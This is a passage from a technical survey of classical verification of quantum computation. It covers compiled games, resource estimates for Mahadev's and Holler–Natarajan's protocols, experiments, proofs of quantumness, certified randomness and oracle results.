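In most runs, the verifier replaces the last step with a self-test. The prover cannot tell which kind of run it is in until it has answered the encrypted question. The verifier pads all encrypted questions to the same length so that their lengths don't reveal the kind of run. A prover that passes the self-test often enough must therefore also hold nearly the right states when the verifier runs Broadbent's protocol.

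The self-test adapts the one by Coladangelo and colleagues. A prover could reverse its G outcomes on some qubits without violating the algebraic relations that the test checks. To detect this, the verifier sometimes uses the encrypted question to request Bell measurements on pairs of qubits, which entangle the qubits' partners with each other. The verifier then asks the prover to measure all the partners in G.

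For example, two partners left in a Bell pair always give different Y outcomes, but the outcomes always agree if the device reverses one of them. The prover does not know which pairs are entangled in which way, so it cannot hide the inconsistency. A device that reverses every G outcome would pass this check, so the verifier adds a CHSH game that uses F and G. An honest prover can lose only the CHSH part, so it passes the whole self-test about 97.6% of the time.

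As with two provers, no test can rule out that the prover uses complex conjugates throughout. Holler and Natarajan prove that an efficient prover cannot exploit a superposition of the original and conjugated versions, so its states look like a random choice between the two. This ambiguity is harmless here because both versions give the same answers.

The total resources are proportional to g, apart from factors that depend on λ and the logarithm of g. This assumes that LWE withstands subexponential-time attacks. If it withstands only polynomial-time attacks, the resources grow as g^(1+ε), where ε can be any positive number. The protocol avoids the shrinking energy gap that makes Mahadev's protocol resource-intensive. However, its number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth, while Mahadev's protocol needs only four messages.

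Broadbent's protocol needs only random states from a fixed list. The protocol in *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* lets the verifier choose the state. For example, the verifier can have the prover prepare an encrypted message that nobody can copy, even though the prover does all the quantum work.

### How the proofs differ from Mahadev's

Mahadev's protocol makes the prover commit to a state through its values of y, and her proof relies on special properties of claw-free functions, including the adaptive hardcore bit. In a compiled game, the verifier encrypts a question, and the proof needs only the encryption's general security and correctness. In 2023, every known quantum homomorphic encryption scheme still used claw-free functions, but none needed the adaptive hardcore bit. The compiler can therefore use Ring-LWE, which may be more efficient. Holler and Natarajan also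 cite newer schemes based on other assumptions.

Proofs about two-prover games do not automatically apply to one-prover protocols. In a two-prover game, nothing Alice does after she answers can affect Bob's qubits, so proofs don't need to account for it. But a single prover holds all the qubits and can perform any operation on them between the two questions.

These proofs also rely on Bob's state being the same whatever Alice was asked. In a compiled game, the prover's states after different encrypted questions may differ, but no efficient device can tell them apart. The operations that a proof uses to compare them must therefore be efficient, even if nobody carries them out. Holler and Natarajan had to construct an explicit quantum circuit for one such operation, which extracts the hidden qubits from the prover's device.

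Compiling a proof produces an argument, because the encryption protects the verifier only against provers that cannot break it. A prover that could read x could cheat in compiled CHSH, just as players can cheat in the original game by communicating.

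## What verification costs

Verification makes a quantum computation more demanding in four ways. The prover does extra quantum work, the verifier spends computing time, the two exchange messages while the prover keeps its qubits intact, and they repeat the procedure until the chance of error is small. A protocol can do well on one of these and badly on another. Mahadev's protocol, for example, takes only four messages, but the prover's quantum work grows much faster than the size of the circuit.

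The prover's extra work can cancel the advantage of using a quantum computer, as Coladangelo and colleagues point out. Quantum search finds one item among N in about √N steps, while a classical computer needs about N. If verification cubes the number of steps, the quantum computer needs about N^1.5, which is more than the classical search takes.

### How the work grows with the circuit

The table uses figures from Coladangelo and colleagues and from Holler and Natarajan for a circuit with g gates and n qubits. "Total resources" covers the provers' operations, Bell pairs and communication, including repetitions. λ is the security parameter.

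| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Total resources | Soundness relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent | 1 | Grow with depth | g | The verifier's source of qubits |
| Reichardt and colleagues | 2 | Polynomial in n | At least g⁸¹⁹² | Separation |
| Grilo | 2 | 1 | At least n × g² | Separation |
| Verifier-on-a-Leash | 2 | Grow with depth | g log g | Separation |
| Dog-Walker | 2 | Constant | g log g | Separation |
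| Mahadev | 1 | 2 (four messages) | g³ × a power of λ | LWE |
| Jiayu Zhang | 1 | Grow with depth | g × a power of λ | LWE and an idealised hash function |
| Holler and Natarajan | 1 | Grow with depth | g × powers of λ and log g | LWE |

Reichardt and colleagues gave no exponent for the first two-prover protocol, but a later paper's often-quoted estimate is g⁸¹⁹² operations for a circuit of g gates. For two gates, that is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ operations. Coladangelo and colleagues cite this estimate and warn that some of the bounds in their comparison are rough. Much of the overhead arises because honest and dishonest provers' scores differ only slightly, so the verifier must play far more CHSH games than the number of Bell pairs the computation needs. The best two-prover protocol before *Verifier-on-a-Leash* needed at least g²⁰⁴⁸ operations. The self-test in *Verifier-on-a-Leash* reduced this to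 g log g because its error does not grow with the number of qubits.

Mahadev's protocol reaches g³ only with an energy test that needs fewer copies than the simple one from post hoc verification, which needs about g⁶. With either test, the overhead comes from the shrinking energy gap. Holler and Natarajan note that a proof of the quantum PCP conjecture would help. The conjecture implies, roughly, that one can rewrite the checks so that a false claim always fails a constant share of them. Zhang's protocol avoids the gap, but it applies to measurement-based computations, and converting an ordinary circuit into that form can add a polynomial factor.

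The totals leave out the time taken by rounds of communication. The leash protocol takes 2d + 1 rounds for a circuit of depth d. With a depth of 10,000 and 50 milliseconds per round trip, the messages alone take about 17 minutes, and the provers have to preserve their qubits throughout.

### Where the cryptographic overhead comes from

In Mahadev's protocol, the prover prepares r copies of an n-qubit state, and each of those r × n qubits needs its own preimage register and its own evaluation of a claw-free function. In the version that Alagic and colleagues write out, the prover does all of this before it receives the challenge, so it has to hold every register at once.

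The LWE parameters set the size of each register. Brakerski and colleagues estimated that their single-claw test would need 2,000 qubits, but with only 50 bits of security, which an attacker could break with about 10¹⁵ operations. Stronger security requires more qubits. *Efficient Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) uses LWE dimensions of 512 to 1,024 for standard security levels, and a string of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 30 bits, would fill about 31,000 qubits.

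The prover also has to evaluate the function in superposition. An ordinary computer multiplies a matrix by a vector quickly and overwrites its intermediate results, but a quantum computer has to undo them step by step, because any leftover trace of the input would destroy the superposition. *Decentralized Consensus from Quantum Proof of Position* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 layers of gates for a cryptographic test that only has to withstand classical cheaters. A verification protocol has to withstand quantum cheaters, so it probably needs more.

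### A circuit with a million gates

These figures allow a rough comparison of two one-prover protocols for a circuit with a million gates. The assumptions are:

- Each function evaluation uses 2,000 error-corrected qubits and 100,000 layers of gates.
- Each layer takes a microsecond, so an evaluation takes 0.1 seconds.
- Mahadev's protocol needs g³ evaluations, one for each qubit the prover commits to.
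- Holler and Natarajan's protocol prepares g qubits, each of which requires 100 Toffoli gates under encryption, and each Toffoli gate costs one evaluation.
- All other constant factors are one.

The figure of 100 Toffoli gates is a guess. It allows for the many simpler gates needed to approximate 45° rotations, which the encryption scheme cannot apply directly.

| Estimate for one run | Mahadev | Holler and Natarajan |
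|---|---|---|
| Function evaluations | 10¹⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Time, one evaluation after another | 3 billion years | 4 months |
| Error-corrected qubits in use at once | 2 × 10²¹ | A few million |

Without verification, the circuit would take about one second. A prover with two million extra qubits could cut the four months to about three hours by evaluating a thousand functions in parallel. The second protocol needs far fewer qubits because the prover can reuse the register after each Toffoli gate.

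The constants missing from these estimates could change the times by several orders of magnitude. Holler and Natarajan's protocol needs only a constant number of runs, but that constant may be large because the verifier has to run the self-test much more often than the computation. The leash protocol, which uses two separated provers and no cryptography, needs g log g operations, or about 20 million. That would take 20 seconds at the same speed, also ignoring constants.

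The verifier would struggle with Mahadev's protocol too. It has to generate 10¹⁸ keys, which would fill a billion terabytes even at an unrealistically small one kilobyte each.

### Verifiers that do less work than the circuit

In every protocol in the first table, the verifier's work grows at least in proportion to the size of the circuit. For classical computations this would make delegation pointless, because the verifier could do the computation itself in the same time. A classical verifier cannot do a quantum computation in that time, so even a slow verifier is useful, but checking a long computation takes a long time.

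A succinct protocol has short messages and a verifier that runs in much less time than the computation. Chia and colleagues gave the first one for quantum computation. For a computation of T steps, the verifier's time grows polynomially with the security parameter and log T. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles log T, from about 20 to 40.

One protocol starts from a two-message version of Mahadev's protocol and moves most of the verifier's work to the prover. A short obfuscated program generates the keys, as in the later protocol of Bartusek and colleagues. The prover also runs the final check, using encrypted trapdoors as in the zero-knowledge protocol of Alagic and colleagues, and attaches a short proof that it did so correctly. The verifier only checks this proof and decrypts the result.

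The two-message protocol of Chia and colleagues requires obfuscation that withstands quantum attacks and a trusted third party to publish a random string in advance. Chia and colleagues also assume that the protocol stays sound when a real hash function, such as SHA-3, replaces the ideal random one. The protocol of Bartusek and colleagues relies only on obfuscation and the hardness of the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

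In 2024, Tony Metger, Natarajan and Tina Zhang obtained succinct arguments from standard assumptions by compiling two-prover games. *Compiling Any MIP\* into a (Succinct) Classical Interactive Argument* (2025) extends compilation to any protocol with several entangled provers. *Succinct Arguments for QMA from Collapsing Hash Functions* (2026) uses hash functions for which no efficient device can tell, given the output, whether someone has measured the input.

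Nobody has yet combined succinctness with the low prover overhead of Holler and Natarajan's protocol. They suggest the compiler in *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* as one way to do this, but reducing the number of rounds would be an important first step.

### What experimenters have run

In *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022), Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Mahadev's protocol on eight trapped calcium ions. The computation was a single gate on one qubit, set by an adjustable angle α, and it output 0 with probability cos²α. The correct answer was "yes" if this probability was above 60% and "no" if it was below 10%.

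Two ions held the history state. Each was entangled with three auxiliary ions, one for the preimage and two for the function's output. If the answer was "yes", an honest device could prepare a state with energy below 0.4, and if it was "no", every state had energy above 0.5. Each circuit used five entangling gates and 19 single-qubit gates, and the team ran it 2,000 times for each data point.

The experiment verified a "yes" for angles up to 10.8°, where the gate outputs 0 about 96% of the time. Perfect hardware would have verified every "yes", up to about 39°, but noise raised the measured energy. Much of that noise came from the verification itself. In one test case, the history state had a fidelity of 94.5% when the team measured it directly and 85.2% when they measured it through the auxiliary ions.

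The experiment had no cryptographic security. Its functions were fixed and had only four possible inputs, so anyone could invert them by trying all four. The function also revealed to the device which measurement the verifier wanted, so a dishonest device could have prepared a different state for each check.

Stricker and colleagues also estimated each term of the energy separately, whereas the secure protocol draws checks at random. With random checks, the thresholds for true and false claims would differ by only 0.4 percentage points for their circuit at 10.8°. By Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier would need about 570,000 copies to keep the chance of a wrong decision below 1%.

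*Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022) describes running an LWE-based protocol on 11 trapped-ion qubits, but that protocol tests whether a device is quantum, not whether its answer to a problem is correct. No later experiment appears to have gone further than Stricker and colleagues' in using a classical verifier to check a single device's answer.

### Hardware for a secure run

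*Theoretical and Experimental Perspectives of Quantum Verification* (2021) presented the simplified protocol and concluded that running it with reasonable security was beyond the technology of the time, even without hardware faults. With faults, the prover also needs error correction, which encodes each logical qubit in many physical ones.

Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* describes next-generation machines with 100 logical qubits that can run perhaps 100,000 gates. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) estimates that each machine would need 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits. These machines would still be too small for cryptographic tests of whether a device is quantum, which take about as many qubits and operations as factoring, according to Quantum Frontiers. Such a test needs only one claw state at a time, while Mahadev's protocol needs one for every qubit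 that the verifier wants measured in the X basis.

Even the circuit with one NOT gate from post hoc verification would require a large machine. Its history state has two qubits, and the energy test needs only 30 copies, so the prover commits to 60 qubits. At 2,000 logical qubits for each committed qubit, the prover would need about 120,000 logical qubits. At 10 to 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, as in the estimate above, that is 1.2 million to 12 million physical qubits. The true number is probably higher, because evaluating a claw-free function could take up to 200 million operations, which would require more error correction than 100,000 gates would.

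## Proofs of quantumness and certified randomness

Securely verifying a whole computation takes far more hardware than anyone has, but a classical verifier can establish weaker claims about a device with less. It might want to know any of three things:

- The device is quantum. The verifier only has to catch classical programs that imitate a quantum computer.
- The device's output is random. The verifier also has to catch quantum devices that fixed their output in advance.
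- The device's answer is correct. The verifier has to catch any device that reports a wrong answer.

A quantum computer can pass a test of quantumness or randomness and still give the wrong answer to a calculation.

*Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) defines a proof of quantumness as a protocol in which an honest quantum prover almost always convinces a classical polynomial-time verifier, while any efficient classical prover succeeds with negligible probability. Despite the name, such a protocol is an argument in the sense used earlier, because a classical prover with unlimited time could cheat.

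### Rewinding a classical program

The 2018 test by Brakerski and colleagues uses a claw-free function. After the device reports an output y, the verifier tosses a coin and asks for either a preimage (x₀ or x₁) or an equation d. A perfect quantum device can meet either request essentially every time.

A classical program can pass 75% of the time by choosing an input, computing y from it and guessing d. To prove that no efficient classical program does noticeably better, one can rewind it:

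1. Run the program until it sends y, and save a copy of its memory.
2. Request a preimage and record the answer.
3. Restore the saved memory and request an equation for the same y.

Suppose the program gives a valid preimage with probability a and a valid equation with probability b. At least one answer is wrong with probability at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so both are right with probability at least a + b − 1. But the adaptive hardcore bit property implies that an efficient device that produces a valid preimage can match it with a valid equation only about half the time, so both are right with probability at most a/2, up to a negligible amount. Ignoring that amount, the two bounds together give a + 2b ≤ 2.

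For example, a program that passed each test 90% of the time would yield both answers at least 80% of the time, which is above the 45% limit. Anyone could use such a program to solve learning with errors (LWE). The overall pass rate, (a + b)/2, is at most 75%, reached when a = 1 and b = 1/2.

As in compiled CHSH, rewinding works only on classical programs, so this limit does not apply to quantum devices.

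A classical program has a good chance of passing a single round, so the verifier repeats the test. *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key* (2026) describes a version where each round uses a new key and the verifier accepts only if no round fails. After 49 rounds, a classical program's chance of passing is below one in a million.

### Why the answers must be random

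The same test shows that a quantum device is producing fresh random bits. A device that almost always passes must hold a qubit close to |+⟩, which it measures in Z to give a preimage. Whether it returns x₀ or x₁ is therefore close to a fair coin toss, and the result isn't determined until the device measures. The verifier computes both preimages with its trapdoor and records a 0 or a 1 depending on which one the device returns.

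To collect many bits, the verifier requests preimages in nearly every round and inserts a few equation tests at secret positions. It changes the key after each equation test. Otherwise the device could reuse one y, one preimage and one guessed d throughout, and half the time it would pass every test without producing any randomness. At the end, the verifier applies an extractor, which condenses partly random data into a shorter, almost uniform string.

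The verifier needs some random bits to choose the keys and positions. If LWE withstands subexponential-time attacks, N rounds use only a power of log N such bits and produce new random bits in proportion to N. The new bits are unpredictable even to an eavesdropper who has unlimited computing power and shares entanglement with the device. This guarantee requires only that the device cannot break LWE during the protocol.

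A quantum device that could break LWE could fix all its answers in advance and still pass the test. No device, however powerful, can do this in a Bell test such as the CHSH game, as long as its two halves cannot communicate. Live Science's *Physicists achieve 'perfect randomness' for the first time ever* describes an experiment at ETH Zurich that used a Bell test on two chips 30 metres apart to turn imperfect random bits into certified ones.

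Another drawback of the cryptographic protocol is that only the holder of the trapdoor can check the randomness. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) discusses an alternative by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, which uses an idealised random function instead. The proof that this alternative produces randomness depends on an unproved conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, and the 2026 paper investigates whether this can be proved without the conjecture.

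### The computational Bell test

Few known functions have an adaptive hardcore bit. *Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the equation test with one that works for any trapdoor claw-free function. Its main example is f(x) = x² mod N, where x is at most N/2 and N is the product of two large primes, which are the trapdoor. Finding two inputs with the same output is as hard as factoring N. For example, with N = 21, 2 and 5 both give 4, and their difference, 3, is a factor of 21.

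A device that cheats on a test of quantumness by factoring N with Shor's algorithm is still quantum, so the test remains valid. The same cheat would invalidate a randomness protocol, which therefore needs a function that even quantum computers cannot break.

The test begins in the same way. The device reports y and holds (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2, and the verifier sometimes requests a preimage and stops. Otherwise they continue:

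1. The verifier sends a random string r.
2. The device computes the parity r·x into an extra qubit, measures the register that holds x in the X basis, and reports the result d.
3. The verifier requests a measurement of the extra qubit at 22.5° or −22.5°, as for Bob in the CHSH game, and accepts the likelier outcome.

For the claw 2 and 5, or 0010 and 0101 in binary, r = 0011 has the same parity with both inputs and leaves the extra qubit in the state |1⟩. With r = 0100 the parities differ, so the qubit ends up in |+⟩ or |−⟩, depending on d. The verifier can work out the state with its trapdoor, and it accepts these answers:

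| State of the extra qubit | Accepted at 22.5° | Accepted at −22.5° |
|---|---|---|
| \|0⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| \|1⟩ | 1 | 1 |
| \|+⟩ | 0 | 1 |
| \|−⟩ | 1 | 0 |

An honest device gives the accepted answer 85.4% of the time. If a classical program gives it with probability p, one can rewind the program and request both angles. Both answers are right with probability at least 2p − 1, and in that case they match if and only if r·x₀ = r·x₁. Rewinding again gives a preimage, say x₀, which together with the two answers lets one calculate r·x₁. If p is above 3/4, the calculated values of r·x₁ are right more than half the time. The Goldreich–Levin theorem, a standard result in cryptography, shows how to reconstruct x₁ from many of these values, which would reveal a claw. For a program that always gives a valid preimage, p therefore cannot exceed 3/4. In general, the preimage pass rate plus 4p is at most 4.

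Other functions might be even easier to use. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) replaces the claw-free function with a preliminary exchange, after which the verifier knows both values and the device holds their superposition. The 3/4 limit still applies whenever a classical prover cannot find both values.

The computational Bell test also makes the device's work easier. A quantum computer normally has to undo its intermediate results, but here it can measure them in the X basis and discard them. This flips some signs in the superposition, but the verifier can work out which ones because only two inputs remain.

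Without error mitigation, the device needs a fidelity of about 83% over the whole circuit to beat the classical limit. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues lower this requirement by replacing the function with (kx)² mod k²N, whose outputs are all multiples of k². The device discards any run whose output isn't a multiple of k², since an error must have occurred. In their simulations, a fidelity of 10% was then enough, but the device had to run for about 4.7 times as long.

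### The trapped-ion experiment

In *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on a trapped-ion computer with up to 11 qubits. The device has to measure y while keeping its other qubits intact, but light from a measured ion can disturb its neighbours. The team therefore split the chain of ions and moved the pieces about half a millimetre apart before measuring.

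In some runs, the team delayed all the measurements until the end, so the device did not commit to y before the next request. The score is a + 2b for the LWE test and a + 4p for the Bell test.

| Test | Valid preimages | Other test passed | Score | Classical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWE, best of four interactive cases | 75.7% | 71.0% | 2.18 | 2 |
| LWE, worst of four interactive cases | 60.1% | 73.7% | 2.08 | 2 |
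| Bell test, N = 8, interactive | 95.2% | 77.7% | 4.06 | 4 |
| Bell test, N = 15, delayed | 93.4% | 79.8% | 4.13 | 4 |
| Bell test, N = 16, delayed | 92.7% | 79.0% | 4.09 | 4 |
| Bell test, N = 21, delayed | 86.4% | 70.0% | 3.66 | 4 |

The device beat the limit in every case except N = 21, which needed the deepest circuit. But these limits apply only to functions too large for a classical computer to break. 15 is easy to factor, so a classical program could have passed every time. The classical control system also acted as the verifier, and the team had compiled its choices into the controller before each run. In the interactive Bell test, the team discarded more than half the runs because y was not a possible output. Zhu and colleagues say a convincing version would need about 1,600 qubits.

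### Randomness from random circuits

Another approach uses existing hardware. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer applies randomly chosen gates to n qubits and measures them all. Some output strings are more likely than others, and a classical computer needs a very long time to find out which.

The usual score for the samples is the cross-entropy benchmark (XEB), which is 2ⁿ times the average probability of the returned strings, minus 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit produces the four strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Honest samples have an average probability of 0.375 and score 0.5, while random guesses average 0.25 and score 0. For large random circuits, perfect samples score about 1.

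Aaronson and Hung (2023) turned this into a randomness protocol in *Certified Randomness from Quantum Supremacy*. If a device returns high-scoring samples too quickly for a classical simulation, it must have used a quantum computer. Under their assumption, no efficient quantum device can score well with predictable strings. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* calls that assumption novel and non-standard.

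Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues ran a modified version over the internet on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 computer, requesting only one sample per circuit (*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, 2025).

- They submitted 60,952 circuits in batches of 30 or 40, and cancelled any batch that took longer than 2.5 seconds per circuit.
- They obtained 30,010 valid samples in an average of 2.154 seconds each, within the limit of 2.2 seconds.
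- They checked 1,522 samples, chosen at random. The XEB score was 0.32, and the pass mark was 0.3.

Checking one sample took an estimated 100.3 seconds on all of Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Running all the checks there would have taken about 42 hours, so the team spread them over four supercomputers. In 18 hours, the quantum computer had produced about twenty times as many valid samples as the team checked.

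The team certified 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, with an error of one in a million. This figure assumes an adversary that, for each circuit, either takes an honest sample from a perfect quantum computer or simulates the circuit classically, with the client's own methods and four times Frontier's power. In 2.2 seconds, the adversary could simulate a circuit with a fidelity of only about 9%. To pass, it would have to take at least 1,297 samples from the quantum computer, each contributing about 55 bits. Against an adversary six times as powerful as Frontier, the certified entropy at the same error falls to zero. The analysis doesn't cover other strategies, and the team says its assumptions rule out immediate use in production.

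The computation needed to check random circuit sampling grows exponentially with the number of qubits, because the verifier has to simulate the circuit. The verifier is therefore not really weaker than a cheating classical server, since it can do the same calculation and has days rather than seconds to finish. In the cryptographic tests, the trapdoor lets the verifier check the answers in polynomial time.

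*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects that this kind of certified randomness relies on claims of quantum supremacy that nobody can certify, because researchers extrapolate them from smaller circuits that a classical computer could have simulated. The extrapolation problem does not affect the 56-qubit score, which the team calculated directly from the circuits it sent. But the certificate still depends on nobody having a much faster way to simulate those circuits.

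Liu, Niroula and colleagues reported a stronger version in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (November 2025), using 64-qubit circuits on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios. The client sends the gates one layer at a time and reveals the measurement bases last. The device holds its state for about 0.9 seconds, but a cheater has only about 30 milliseconds left after learning the bases. Of 23,651 circuits, 53 missed the 40-millisecond deadline. The client assigns late answers a probability of zero in the score instead of discarding them, so the server gains nothing by withholding bad samples. The XEB score was 0.586 on 11,961 samples, which the team checked on the Aurora supercomputer. The team also analysed an adversary capable of general quantum computation, and started from imperfect random bits, whereas the earlier protocol needed perfect ones.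 They argue that the exponential computation is tolerable because circuits only have to be large enough to defeat simulation and need not keep growing.

A hidden pattern in the circuit could let the verifier check the output with little computation. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* suggests that the verifier pick a secret string and design a random-looking circuit that outputs it unusually often. The verifier then only has to check whether the string turns up. *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (Das and Priyadarshi, 2026) proposes a related scheme in which scoring a sample takes time proportional to n instead of 2ⁿ. It proves soundness only in an ideal model where the circuit reveals nothing about the secret, and a classical server that learned the secret would pass.

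### Fewer layers and stronger assumptions

The cryptographic tests need deep circuits, and the 2018 test also requires the device to keep its qubits intact while it waits for a request. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (Gheorghiu, 2026) removes the wait and nearly all the depth. The device receives one challenge, runs one circuit, measures everything at the end and sends one reply.

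The proposal builds on a one-round test by Arabadjieva and colleagues, in which the device sends y and d together and never has to give a preimage. The proof therefore can't get a preimage by rewinding a classical program. It instead uses a knowledge assumption, which states roughly that if a classical algorithm outputs a point near a lattice, an efficient procedure can extract the closest lattice point from the algorithm's input and random bits. Applying this assumption to y gives a preimage to pair with d. A quantum device violates the assumption because it can produce y without having either preimage, and the test exploits that difference.

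Gheorghiu then rewrites the honest device's calculation so that the number of layers grows only as log log λ, where λ is the security parameter. Raising λ from a thousand to a million increases log log λ from about 3.3 to 4.3. If single gates could act on any number of qubits, a constant number of layers would be enough. An honest device almost always passes, and classical programs that run in subexponential time pass at most about 3/4 of the time.

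This requires more than the hardness of LWE. The knowledge assumption is not falsifiable, so no efficient referee could confirm that someone had broken it. The rewriting also needs a stronger hardcore bit property, in which the cheater may combine its chosen parity with carry bits from sums of the LWE equations. Gheorghiu gives some evidence for this property, but nobody has derived it from standard LWE. The device still needs a number of qubits that grows polynomially with λ.

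### What "verifiable" means in claims of quantum advantage

Companies also use "verifiable" for results that no classical computer has checked. *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, October 2025) announced that Google's Willow chip had measured out-of-time-order correlators, numbers that describe how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Google claimed the chip was 13,000 times faster than the best supercomputer (Bloomberg, *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough on Willow Chip*, 2025). Google says verifiability means getting the same answer again on its own quantum computer or another of the same calibre (quoted in TechRepublic, *Google's Latest Quantum Experiment Moves from Hype to Proof*).

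This is an improvement on random circuit sampling, where two perfect devices return different strings. But a sceptic would have to trust the other quantum computer, and two machines could share a fault. Science News' *Quantum 'echoes' reveal the potential of Google's quantum computer* noted at the time that no other quantum computer had repeated the result. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) uses the more accurate term "reproducible".

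IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, from July 2026, uses another standard. It describes three papers with "built-in validation", including one that validates the process of the computation instead of comparing its answer with a classical one. Such validation can show an operator that a machine is working properly, but a customer who distrusts the operator needs a test that the operator cannot fake.

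Reproducibility also does not show that a task is hard for classical computers. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time classical method for estimating these correlators in typical one-dimensional circuits. It is still an open question whether quantum computers have an advantage in two dimensions, the layout of Google's chip.

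## One prover without cryptography

Every protocol so far that lets a fully classical verifier check any BQP computation with a single prover relies on an unproved assumption about what the prover cannot compute. The strict form of Gottesman's question is whether a protocol can do this without such an assumption, and it is still open. In such a protocol, the honest prover must run in quantum polynomial time, but soundness must hold against a prover with unlimited computing power.

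A positive answer would also mean that every quantum computation has a classical record that a weak machine can spot-check. The record would be an enormous table of the prover's replies to every possible series of questions, and Aaronson and colleagues point out that the verifier could check it by reading a few entries. The protocols with two entangled provers don't provide an obvious record of this kind, because they test what the devices physically do.

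### Problems that already have such proofs

Mantri lists the problems for which researchers have found proofs of this kind. In the table, coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. MA is like NP, but the verifier may toss coins. AM contains the problems that have interactive proofs with a constant number of messages.

| Problem | Messages | What is known about its difficulty |
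|---|---|---|
| Factoring, and others whose witnesses a quantum computer can find | 1 | In both NP and coNP |
| Size of a solvable group, given as a black box | 3 | In AM |
| Certain questions about circuits with two layers of Hadamard gates | 1 | In MA |
| Recursive Fourier sampling | Polynomially many | Outside MA relative to an oracle |

Matthew McKague found the protocol for recursive Fourier sampling. The basic problem is to find a secret n-bit string s from a table that lists the parity s·x for every n-bit string x. A quantum computer can recover s by reading the table once in superposition, while a classical computer needs n readings. In the recursive version, each entry of the table is the answer to a smaller problem of the same kind, with its own secret. Each level multiplies the number of readings by about n for a classical computer, but only by a constant for a quantum computer.

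A secret of this kind is easy to check with random tests. If the prover names a wrong string s′, then s′·x differs from s·x for exactly half of all x. The verifier can pick a random x, require a proof of that entry one level down, and repeat this at each level until it reaches entries it can read itself. Most quantum computations have no known structure like this.

Two more general approaches have also fallen short. One is to design interactive proofs that follow the steps of a quantum computation instead of reducing it to a huge sum. Dorit Aharonov, Itai Arad and Vidick proposed such a protocol, based on the checks for a history state, but nobody knows how to run its honest prover on a quantum computer. Aharonov and Ayal Green later designed one whose honest prover must distinguish probabilities that differ by an exponentially small amount, which would take an ordinary quantum computer exponentially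 many runs.

The other approach is to hide the computation from the prover, as Broadbent's verifier does with its secret qubits. Scott Aaronson, Alexandru Cojocaru, Alexandru Gheorghiu and Elham Kashefi showed that a classical verifier probably cannot do this against a prover with unlimited power. If the messages reveal nothing except the input's length, they look the same for every input of that length. One recorded conversation could then be used for all of them, and a witness for a particular input would be a set of secret coin tosses that fits the recording. This would put BQP in MA with advice, where the MA verifier receives one fixed extra string for each input length. The researchers constructed an oracle relative to which this containment fails. Their result doesn't apply to encryption that is merely hard to break, or to protocols that verify without hiding anything.

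### What an oracle can show

A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every party gets access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Suppose an oracle stores a table of 2ⁿ bits, and a prover claims that they are all 0. If this claim had an interactive proof, an honest prover could get the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3 when it was true. If one randomly chosen bit is then changed to 1 and a dishonest prover gives the same replies as before, the verifier can notice the change only by reading that bit. With n = 50 and a million bits read, the chance of this is about one in a billion. The verifier therefore still accepts the claim almost two thirds of the time, so no interactive proof can work for every such table.

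Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser proved in 1988 that, relative to a suitable oracle, some problems in coNP have no interactive proof. Without an oracle, every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. These proofs rely on a description of the claim, such as a formula. To prove that a formula is false for all 2ⁿ inputs, the prover and verifier turn it into a polynomial and evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. An oracle answers only for strings of bits, so the verifier cannot compute the polynomial at those other numbers.

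The standard protocol for BQP fails relative to some oracles for the same reason. Aaronson and colleagues explain that the other known protocols don't relativize either. The verifier in Aharonov, Arad and Vidick's protocol must compute numbers that can depend on the sum of all the oracle's entries. The protocols with entangled provers need a self-test for each gate, and nobody has one for a gate that queries an oracle.

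### Two provers with no entanglement

In April 2026, Aaronson and colleagues gave the first protocol for BQP that relativizes. It has a classical verifier and two provers that cannot communicate and share no entanglement. Aaronson and colleagues first construct an exponentially long table that the verifier can spot-check, then have the provers answer questions about it.

The table describes the state of the quantum computer after each gate. It gives the probability that each bit is 1, conditional on the bits before it, and a phase for each complete string. The table takes this form because a verifier given only a list of amplitudes could not pick strings with the right probabilities, or even confirm that the probabilities add up to 1.

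Suppose the table for a two-qubit state gives a probability of 0.36 that the first bit is 1, and a probability of 0 that the second bit is 1 if the first one is. If the phase of the string 10 is −1, its amplitude is −√(0.36 × 1) = −0.6, and the amplitude of 11 is 0. To sample a string, the verifier reads the first probability, tosses a coin with that bias, reads the probability for the next bit given that result, and so on. Computing an amplitude and sampling a string each take a number of readings proportional to the number of qubits. Every table filled in this way describes some valid quantum state.

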